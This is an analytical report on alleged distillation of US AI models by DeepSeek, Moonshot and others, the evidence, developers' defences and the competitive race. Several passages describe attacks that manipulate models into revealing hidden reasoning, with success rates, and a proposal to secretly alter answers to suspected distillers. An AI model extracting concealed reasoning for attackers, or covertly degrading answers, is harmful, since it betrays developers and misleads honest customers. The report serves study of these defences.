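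On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the most detailed government document, a joint advisory. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens in millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. CyberScoop quoted the agencies as calling such campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy.

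The agencies described DeepSeek as running organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. DeepSeek was then finishing V3 and R1. The agencies' account supports the suspicion that Microsoft's researchers had in autumn 2024, though the agencies may be relying partly on the same records. The campaigns could have supplied training data for R1, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

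The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

They also pointed out, correctly, that the $5.6 million training cost covers only chip time and leaves out any data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. But the price of that data was probably small. R1's fine-tuning set contained 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens. Even if DeepSeek had bought all of them from an American company at $60 per million, more than thirteen times the price of o3-mini's output, the bill would have been about $260,000, less than 5% of the published figure. If DeepSeek did distil, the main cost missing from the figure is that of building the teacher model, which OpenAI or Anthropic had paid.

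### Moonshot and GPT-6 Astra

The accusations of autumn 2026 concern models released long after R1. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models that had begun in the first week of July. The operators had manipulated the models into revealing this reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI tied part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that it offered no hard evidence for the link. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, Kratsios had accused Moonshot in July of taking capabilities from Anthropic's Fable model in a similar way.

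On 28 October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. A Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), identified these as Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgrade of V4.1-Flash that DeepSeek launched on 17 October.

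Astra came out in early September, about six weeks before DeepSeek's upgrade. V3's main training run alone took about eight weeks, so if the report is right, Astra's outputs probably went into the later stages of training, where a smaller amount of good data makes a large difference. The report cited unnamed people "with direct knowledge of the matter". IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) noted that no public technical evidence confirmed the report.

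The table separates the evidence about R1 from the evidence about later models.

| Accusation | Model or period | Evidence made public | Bearing on R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft, January 2025 | Autumn 2024 | Press report of suspicious traffic | Direct, but without details |
| OpenAI's letter, February 2026 | R1's successors | Description of accounts linked to DeepSeek staff | Indirect |
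| Anthropic, February 2026 | No dates given for DeepSeek | Number and kinds of exchanges, basis of attribution | Unknown |
| White House, April 2026 | General | Summary of what the government believed | None specific to R1 |
| NSA, FBI and CISA, September 2026 | From late 2024 | Companies, target models and methods | The dates overlap with R1's development |
| OpenAI against Moonshot, September 2026 | From July 2026 | Description of the campaign | None |
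| The Information, October 2026 | V4.1-Flash upgrade and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anonymous sources | None |

The later accusations make the earlier one more believable, since a company that collects rivals' outputs in 2026 may well have done so in 2024. But they are not evidence of how much R1's training depended on such outputs. Just Security went too far in treating the February 2026 disclosures as proof that China's apparent efficiency had not come from engineering alone. The claim may be true, but OpenAI and Anthropic had not shown that the exchanges they described were used to train R1, the model that made China look efficient.

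### How much data was involved?

DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's report (150,000 of 16 million). MiniMax had almost 90 times as many. Anthropic still listed DeepSeek first, and most of the headlines mentioned DeepSeek because it was well known.

The 150,000 exchanges could still be useful despite being a small share of the total. If each had become one training example, they would make up about 19% of a set as large as R1's. They could also have been used for grading. To train the model that scored R1's answers for helpfulness, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had V3 judge each pair four times, for a total of 264,000 judgements. At one judgement per exchange, Claude could have supplied more than half that number.

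But these comparisons only show what that much data could do. Anthropic published its report thirteen months after R1's release, and the exchanges may all have happened after R1 was finished. They also involved Claude, whereas the accusation about R1 has mostly concerned OpenAI's models.

### DeepSeek's account

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in the peer-reviewed version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature*. The paper says the company trained V3's base model only on "plain web pages and e-books, without incorporating any synthetic data", meaning text that DeepSeek had generated with a model for use in training. It acknowledges that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model might have learned indirectly. It denies that DeepSeek intentionally included OpenAI's outputs in the "cooldown", the last part of this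 training, when developers often use their best data.

The concession makes one common kind of evidence, R1 sounding like an OpenAI model, much weaker. People had posted ChatGPT's answers all over the web by 2024, so any model trained on enough web text could have picked up ChatGPT's phrases without its developer buying or extracting OpenAI's outputs.

These statements cover only the base model's training. On the later stages, Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster* reports that DeepSeek said R1 had not learned by copying other models' reasoning examples. This denial does not rule out that the general examples DeepSeek reused from V3 included other models' ordinary answers.

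Peer review improved DeepSeek's account of R1's training but could not verify it. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the reviewers' comments led the team to clarify what kinds of data it had used. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the AI company Hugging Face, called the review "a very welcome precedent", because outsiders find it hard to judge a model's risks if its developer keeps the process private. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so that others could check and improve its methods. Reviewers can judge whether a method is clear and likely to work, but they cannot tell from the paper whether DeepSeek left out a source of data, and DeepSeek has not released the data.

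R1-Zero is the best evidence in DeepSeek's favor. DeepSeek trained it through reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate, and it scored within two points of the finished R1 on the AIME. If the report of that run is accurate, R1 did not need o1's chains of thought to become good at mathematics.

R1-Zero still needed a capable base model. Guo and colleagues wrote that V3's base model was trained on a lot of written-out reasoning, which let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of that reasoning may have been OpenAI model output collected from the web. Nobody knows how much, if anything, OpenAI's output contributed. To measure this, DeepSeek would have to retrain the base model without that output, which would cost about as much as the original run.

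### China's reply and the charge of double standards

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the April memorandum "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. On 9 September, the day after the advisory, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) quoted the spokesperson in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times, and objected that the agencies had provided no evidence.

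The point about technique is correct but does not answer the charge. The agencies had themselves called distillation "a legitimate and useful technique", in a passage that Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reproduces. They objected to companies getting around access restrictions and breaking the terms of use. The complaint about evidence is fairer, because the agencies listed companies, target models and methods but readers cannot check the accusations.

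The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that American companies had trained on the outputs of Chinese models. Many probably have, but DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that permits this and invited people to do it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use their models this way.

The charge of hypocrisy is harder to dismiss when it concerns American companies' own training data. OpenAI wants to be free to train on copyrighted text over the owners' objections, but it objects when DeepSeek trains on text that OpenAI's models generated. OpenAI can reply that its customers agree to its terms, whereas a newspaper whose articles it collected from the web had no such agreement with it. That difference matters legally, but OpenAI's conduct may still be the less fair of the two, since OpenAI at least charged for the outputs it sold.

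Commentators at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the coordinated American response as a sign of unease about Chinese open-source models. American companies have a commercial motive for the accusations, but this motive has no bearing on whether DeepSeek copied their models.

### Breach of contract, copyright infringement and theft

American officials often describe distillation as theft. The House bill is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and Moolenaar accused China's ruling party of a plan to "steal, copy, and kill". The word "theft" covers several wrongs that have different tests and remedies.

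Breach of contract is the clearest fit, because a customer who agrees not to train a competing model on a company's outputs and then trains one has broken the agreement. A breach would be harder to prove against someone who bought the outputs from a reseller, because the reseller may be the only one who accepted the terms. The claim would not apply to what DeepSeek admits, which is collecting web pages where other people had posted ChatGPT's answers, because that breaks no agreement with OpenAI. Using false identities to open accounts could be a separate wrong, such as fraud.

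Copyright infringement would be a weak claim against training on a model's outputs. American copyright law protects works by human authors, and a model's answer to a mathematics problem has no human author. The law also protects a text's wording, not the ideas or skills a reader takes from it. OpenAI would find it especially hard to claim broad protection for its models' outputs while arguing that training on other people's books is lawful.

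Theft in the ordinary sense would mean taking something a company had kept private, such as model weights or confidential files. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The public accusations about R1 instead concern answers that OpenAI sold to anyone with an account. The campaign that OpenAI described in September 2026 comes closer to theft, because it targeted reasoning that the company hid.

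These distinctions also matter for security. A company can protect its weights perfectly and still have its models distilled, because distillation needs only the outputs that customers receive.

### What is established, and which records would settle the rest

DeepSeek has admitted that R1's base model learned from some text that OpenAI's models had written. People at DeepSeek were probably also collecting American models' outputs directly by late 2024, though this has not been proved. Microsoft's researchers suspected it at the time, and three government agencies later reported it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since linked similar activity to DeepSeek's staff.

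The claim that R1 was trained on any of those outputs remains an allegation. If it was, they were most likely among the general examples that came from V3. R1 probably did not get most of its mathematical ability by copying o1, because o1's reasoning was hidden and R1-Zero reached nearly the same scores without imitation. This judgement relies on DeepSeek's description of the R1-Zero run.

Three sets of records would settle most of the question:

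- OpenAI's and Microsoft's logs of the suspicious accounts from autumn 2024, including the text that the models returned.
- The examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3 and R1, with the origin of each.
- DeepSeek's records of which models graded answers or rewrote examples during training.

An investigator could search the fine-tuning examples for text from the logs. Two models often give the same short answer, but they are very unlikely to write the same several hundred tokens independently, so several long matches would be close to proof. Grading would not leave matching text in those examples, so detecting it requires the third set of records.

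Neither company has much reason to publish its records. OpenAI would expose customers' data and its detection methods, and DeepSeek would give away some of its most valuable material and perhaps prove its rivals right. An independent examiner could compare the records in confidence, but only if both companies agreed or a court ordered it.

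## What did developers do to protect their models?

In 2025 and 2026, American developers hid more of their models' reasoning, checked who their customers were and tightened security inside their offices. They were preparing for rivals to train on their models' outputs, although nobody has proved that DeepSeek trained R1 on them. Each measure protects at least one of three things: a model's weights from theft, its outputs from rivals, and the public from misuse.

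### Weights, outputs and the public

A measure can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. For example, guarding the weights does not stop distillation, and a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents does not hinder a rival who only wants a better programming model.

Requests meant for distillation can look ordinary. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic described a typical one, in which the user told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Anthropic could recognise the campaign only because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of that prompt tens of thousands of times.

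Stolen weights would be the worst loss, because the thief would have the model itself and could remove its refusals. Amodei told Schneider in February 2025 that running a stolen model would be fairly easy, though using it to develop the next one would be much harder. He thought it would be "quite challenging" to protect the most powerful models from theft by governments for even two years.

| Measure | Date | Protects weights | Protects outputs | Protects the public | Began before R1? |
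|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or summarised reasoning | OpenAI from September 2024, Google and Anthropic from May 2025 | – | Yes | Indirectly | Only at OpenAI |
| Identity checks at OpenAI | Announced April 2025 | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tighter internal security at OpenAI | Reported July 2025 | Yes | – | If it prevents a theft | Yes |
| Anthropic's bar on Chinese-controlled companies | September 2025 | – | Yes | Partly | No, but it extended an older ban |
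| Detection of distillation and sharing of indicators | Expanded in 2026 | – | Yes | Indirectly | Partly |
| Stronger protection of hidden reasoning | August to November 2026 | – | Yes | Indirectly | No |

### Hiding the chain of thought

OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought when it introduced o1-preview, four months before R1, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but switched to summaries with Claude 4 in May, the same month Google began summarising Gemini's reasoning. By early 2026, hiding raw reasoning was normal practice, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies.

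Amodei told Schneider that hiding the reasoning makes a model "much harder to distill". Anthropic later measured the effect by training student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by the financial journalist 许, reports that a student trained on the full text solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. Summaries therefore raised the failure rate from about 20% to 28%, which would be a real handicap for a rival but would still leave it with a good programming model.

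### Checking customers and staff

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that organisations would need to verify themselves with a government-issued ID to use some future models through its API (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*). OpenAI explained that a "small minority" of developers broke its usage policies, according to *OpenAI may soon require a verified ID to access future AI models*. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit makes it harder to run thousands of fake accounts, so the check also works against distillation. For some products, OpenAI also checks a business's registration and tax records, according to its current guidance, *API Organization Verification*.

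Anthropic already prohibited the use of Claude in China, but Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to any business majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or another unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or work with the intelligence services. The Decoder reported that Anthropic also worried they would use distillation to speed up their own AI development.

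The main evidence about internal security is a July 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had sped up an existing security drive after R1's release. OpenAI limited which employees could know about sensitive projects, kept important technology on offline computers, and required fingerprint scans to enter some rooms. These measures guard against spies and disloyal staff, but not against distillation, which OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of using.

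### Cooperation between rivals

OpenAI and Microsoft were watching for suspicious accounts in autumn 2024, and in 2026 companies began to do this together. Anthropic announced in February that it was sharing technical signs of distillation with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. It had also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because distillers had abused these accounts most often. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information.

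The three companies are competitors, but they have a practical reason to cooperate. Distillers spread their requests over many accounts, models and platforms, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, so each company sees only part of a campaign. Strong defences at one company may also send distillers to another. The problem extends beyond China. Google had reported frequent attempts to copy its models by researchers and by private companies "all over the world", according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

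### Did the defences work?

The earlier measures did not stop distillation. According to Aigazine, OpenAI had spent a year hardening its systems when it told Congress in February 2026 that distillation had continued and become more sophisticated. The Taipei Times reported that OpenAI also complained of networks of unauthorised resellers.

Anthropic also had trouble with resellers. It found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

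The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI suggests that Anthropic's ownership rule had little effect on determined developers. The agencies date campaigns against Claude by Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun to late 2025 or early 2026, mostly or entirely after the rule took effect. They also accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and government testers were examining K3 by July.

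It is less clear whether hiding the reasoning protected o1. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train V3 and R1. o1 is not on their list, possibly because its hidden reasoning made it a poor target, but the list includes GPT-5, which also hides its reasoning. Most of the listed models also came out after R1, so the list is weak evidence of how DeepSeek trained the original R1.

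By 2026 some attackers could extract reasoning that developers meant to hide. OpenAI, which had hidden Astra's reasoning from ordinary users, tested this by attacking its own models. On average, 54.0% of its attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, compared with 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, the Chinese news site DoNews reported.

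On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported a similar improvement, citing "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%. The company had restricted how customers can reuse Claude's earlier reasoning, trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract it, and banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

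Both results are encouraging, but each has a weakness. OpenAI's figures come from attacks the company chose, and distillers will look for others. Anthropic's figure comes from real traffic, but it includes only the distillation Anthropic detects. If some distillers learned to pass as ordinary customers, the measured amount would fall even though the copying continued.

Neither defence covers every route. Martindale (2026) wrote in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that buying conversations other people have had with a model "remains an elusive vector". Those people may be real customers with valid IDs, so account checks would not expose them. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July 2026 that technology could solve the problem. The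 autumn results support this for hidden reasoning, but companies still have to show customers the answers they pay for.

### Less reasoning to inspect

O'Shei, a software developer, objected to OpenAI's defences because customers pay for the model's reasoning and need it to check on agents that work by themselves. A chain of thought can show that a model is cheating or has misunderstood its task before the model does any damage. O'Shei conceded that the reasoning is not always reliable, but wrote that it often gives the first sign that something is going wrong.

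OpenAI and Anthropic can still read the full text and run automatic monitors on it, but outsiders have to trust a summary written by another model. An outside researcher who wants to know whether a model reasons about deceiving its users can study all of R1's text but not all of GPT-6.2 Astra's. Developers could reduce this problem by giving vetted researchers the full text under a contract that forbids training on it.

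### Customers shut out by mistake

Identity checks exclude some honest customers. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user who had paid since the first day could not use the newest tools, though they later got access. Another cancelled because of worries about leaked IDs. In another thread, *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a customer had verified a personal account and then could not verify a business account older than ChatGPT. A few complaints do not show how common this is, but according to OpenAI's guidance, staff cannot manually override a result. Anthropic's ownership rule is even less selective, because it shuts out a Chinese-owned business in Europe that only wants help with its accounting.

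Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee that companies have to trade off preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. The same trade-off applies to preventing distillation. The Frontier Model Forum pointed out that every common distillation method also has harmless uses. A teacher might ask a model to explain how it graded an essay, and a distiller might ask for the same explanation to train another model.

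The most troubling proposal came from the three security agencies, whose September 2026 advisory recommended that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the data they collect less valuable. The Next Web objected that customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers without any way of knowing. CyberInsider reported that the agencies meant this for cases in which a company is highly confident in its suspicion.

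If distillation is rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attempt at distillation, and that a classifier catches all of these but also flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag 100 real attempts and about 1,000 legitimate requests, so ten out of eleven altered answers would go to honest customers. A company could make fewer mistakes by judging an account's behaviour over weeks, but it would still make some.

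Secretly altering a model's answers could harm ordinary customers more than the distillers it is aimed at. If Anthropic openly blocks a customer's request, the customer can rephrase it or complain, but a customer who receives subtly faulty code may install it. Distillers are better able to notice the alteration, since the agencies describe them as running sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

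Anthropic had already learned that customers dislike hidden interventions. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, some of the model's safeguards were invisible to users. Within days it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had chosen invisible safeguards because they were quicker to build and flagged very few legitimate requests, but the low error rate did not make the secrecy acceptable.

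### Does preventing copying protect the public?

OpenAI and Anthropic both present their defences as a safety measure, arguing that copied abilities come without safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* opens with a section on "why distillation is a safety issue". Anthropic gives the example of Z.ai (Zhipu), which it accuses of distilling the hacking abilities of leading American models.

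A student model does not inherit the filters on its teacher's servers, but there is less evidence that distillation itself makes a model less safe. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* cites an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused fewer dangerous requests than comparable Western models. Kimi might have refused few requests even without distillation. Almost every attack in Cisco's test succeeded against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and nobody has accused Meta of distilling a rival to make it. The Nexairi Mentis article also describes research in which a student acquired a teacher's unsafe behavior even after researchers had removed the explicit examples from the data. Safe behavior might transfer this way too, though that research did not show it. A fair test would train two copies of one model, one with a rival's outputs and one without,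 and compare how often each refuses dangerous requests.

Whether safeguards survive distillation matters less for open-weight models, because users can remove them anyway. The better argument for preventing distillation is that it could delay dangerous models. If distillation lets a Chinese developer publish a model with dangerous hacking skills six months earlier, preventing it gives software companies six more months to fix their products. The benefit depends on how much Chinese developers rely on the outputs of American models, which nobody outside those developers knows. The autumn 2026 defences should provide some evidence. If they work and Chinese developers rely heavily on those outputs, open-weight models should fall further behind during 2027 than their present three to eight months.

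### Which measures would pay for themselves?

A company that cared only about revenue would still hide its models' reasoning and guard their weights, because a rival that copies a model can sell something similar for less. It would also share signs of distillation with its competitors, since a cheap copy of any leading model takes customers from all of them.

Anthropic disputes that its defences are in its commercial interest. According to 许, it said that it had given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by turning distillers away, and that doing nothing would have been easier because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic probably did lose revenue in the short term. But those customers were buying the means to compete with it, so a company planning a few years ahead might turn them away for commercial reasons alone. Anthropic also recovers some of the cost, because since 24 September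 2026 it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

Identity checks are harder to classify. They deter rivals and criminals but also drive away some potential customers. Anthropic's ownership rule goes further than revenue alone would justify, since a purely commercial company would refuse Chinese AI developers but keep selling to Chinese-owned shops and banks. The rule fits Anthropic's stated worry about the Chinese government. It also fits the company's campaign for export controls, which would look inconsistent if Anthropic sold Claude to the same companies.

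The filters against biological weapons that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 have the weakest commercial case. They use computing power, sometimes block legitimate researchers, and do nothing to stop a rival from copying Claude's programming skills. They may spare Anthropic a scandal or a lawsuit, but they mainly benefit people who will never be its customers.

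## Would these changes have come without R1?

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Donald Trump took office. Much of what American developers changed in the following months could therefore have been a response to the new government, to one another or to older deadlines. These events fell within three weeks of the release:

- On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.
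- On 21 January OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, at the White House.
- On 23 January Trump signed his order on American dominance in AI.
- In the first week of February Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced $75 billion of spending on AI infrastructure for the year, and Amazon forecast $100 billion of capital spending.
- On 10 and 11 February governments and companies met in Paris, at the summit for which developers had promised to publish safety frameworks. Staff of the US AI Safety Institute had planned to attend, but the Trump administration stopped them, Transformer reported.

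R1 probably did not cause the first three events, because they came before the stock market fell on 27 January and before most politicians noticed DeepSeek. Trump then called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" but also "very much a positive development", because it promised the same results for less money. Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, described the political response as rather subdued.

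The causes of these changes are hard to separate, as an example from Google shows. About two weeks after R1's release, the company removed from its ethical guidelines a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. It may have been worried about China. It may also have been responding to the new US administration, which had just taken office, wanted American dominance in AI, and was a potential customer for military AI.

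### Why a close rival might make a developer less careful

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of a race to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the precautions the losers took.

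A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose Team A has a capability of 1.5, Team B has 1.0, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A takes every precaution, B can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 0.5. Winning that way is worth less than 0.5 to B, while A's safe win is worth 0.5 to B. B therefore has no reason to cut its safety, and A wins safely.

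Now suppose A's capability is only 1.1. If A took every precaution, B could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.9, and winning would be worth almost 0.9 to B. A has to cut its safety to stay ahead, and B can respond by cutting further. This ends when A's safety reaches 0.2. B would then have to go down to 0.1 to win, and winning at that level is worth no more to B than letting A win. A still wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

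Both teams would do better if they could agree to take every precaution. A would still win, and the outcome would be worth 1 to A instead of 0.2 and 0.5 to B instead of 0.1. The 2026 proposals for a law to slow down every developer follow the same logic.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5, and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2. Their formulas give no risk of disaster if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, a 19% risk if each team knows only its own, and a 23% risk if each also knows its rival's. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. If it also knows its rival's capability, it takes risks whenever the rival is close, even if both are strong. But when enmity is low and skill matters little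 compared with risk-taking, knowing the rival's capability as well can make the race safer.

R1's release let American developers measure their lead instead of guessing, because DeepSeek published test scores, a description of its method and the weights themselves. They already knew some of this. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had for over a year regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer. He said the news for people who had not been watching was that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones that could make models at or near the frontier.

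One more competitor makes less difference when there are already several. With the same numbers as before and all capabilities public, the risk of disaster is 23% with two teams, 45% with five and 50% with six. If the model is roughly right, American companies already had most of their reason to hurry before R1, because they were racing each other.

These percentages only illustrate the argument, and several of the model's assumptions fail for R1:

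- The model's race has one winner and then ends. OpenAI could lose first place for a month and win it back, so it had less reason to gamble than Team A.
- Every precaution in the model costs speed. Protecting model weights from theft is different, because it helps a leader stay ahead.
- The teams' capabilities are independent of one another. In reality DeepSeek's published method helped its rivals, and distillation may let a follower gain from the leader's progress.
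- Each team feels the same enmity towards all the others. Amodei would mind a Chinese victory far more than an American competitor's, so R1 may have mattered more to him than a sixth American company would have.

### Three checks for causation

The model gives a reason to suspect R1, but only evidence about particular decisions can show that it had an effect. Three questions help:

1. Had the company planned the change, or already done something similar, before R1?
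2. Did it cite R1 or Chinese competition as a reason?
3. Did similar changes follow later Chinese releases?

Each check can mislead. A rival can speed up a plan that already exists, and a company can use China as an excuse. A company that adapted to Chinese competition in 2025 might have had nothing left to change in 2026. The third check is still the closest to repeating the experiment, because the later releases came in different political circumstances.

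### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. The release did not set off "another scramble among US AI developers", which ITPro's *DeepSeek rocked Silicon Valley in January 2025* had suggested earlier that year might happen. BusinessWorld reported that the market reaction was subdued, and there is no public sign that any American developer brought a release forward or weakened a safeguard because of V4. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same week, according to Fortune (2026), but it must have built the model before it could test V4. Anthropic was still restricting access to Mythos Preview.

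The calm reaction to V4 has two plausible explanations. V4 was about eight months behind the best American models in the US government's tests, so it may have been less of a threat than R1. Or companies and investors may have come to expect cheap Chinese models after R1, in which case the calm was one of R1's effects. A Chinese model closer to the frontier would be a better test of these explanations.

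### Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled such a model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as R1. It came third on one broad index of AI models, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*.

K3 also came as a surprise. Fortune (2026) reported that many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model this good for another six months. *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026) compared the excitement over K3 to the panic over DeepSeek and quoted the analyst Patrick Moorhead, who called it an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the earlier one.

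Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. K3, released ten weeks later, did not refute that estimate, though Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented it as a sign of how fast such a lead can shrink. K3 did well on general benchmarks, but government testers found it far behind the best models at writing exploits.

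OpenAI's first comments on K3 resembled its comments on R1 in January 2025. Greg Brockman, its president, called K3 "pretty good" and said he had seen estimates that China was perhaps four months behind. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI总裁首次评价Kimi K3，还提到了中美模型差距* (2026), a Chinese summary of his interview with Bloomberg, he also said that OpenAI still had a huge advantage and that open-weight models are not really free, because running them takes expensive computing power. Altman and Chen had likewise praised R1, insisted on OpenAI's strengths and played down talk about cost. But Brockman does not seem to have promised earlier releases. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working on their next models, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, when K3 appeared.

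Brockman also said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*, 2026). This time the White House made the accusation, and Anthropic's head of public policy thanked it. The researcher Braden Hancock doubted that Moonshot could have trained K3 on Fable in time, because Fable had been public only since 1 July (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying*, 2026). But Anthropic first launched Fable on 9 June, before the US government had it temporarily withdrawn, so Moonshot may have had slightly longer than Hancock assumed.

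### Cheaper models and different politics

The commercial response to K3 most resembled the response to R1. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by about 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut the mid-range version's price by 20% and left the top version's unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that such cuts often come months after a launch, but GPT-5.6 had launched only three weeks earlier. Anthropic then released Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) linked both moves to customers switching to cheaper Chinese models.

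The first check weakens the link between K3 and OpenAI's price cut. OpenAI attributed the cut to greater efficiency, and it was already considering price cuts in June, before K3, when Altman called costs "a huge issue" (Quartz (2026)). K3 may still have made the cut earlier or deeper. Similarly, OpenAI had already scheduled o3-mini, but R1 may have led it to offer the model on better terms.

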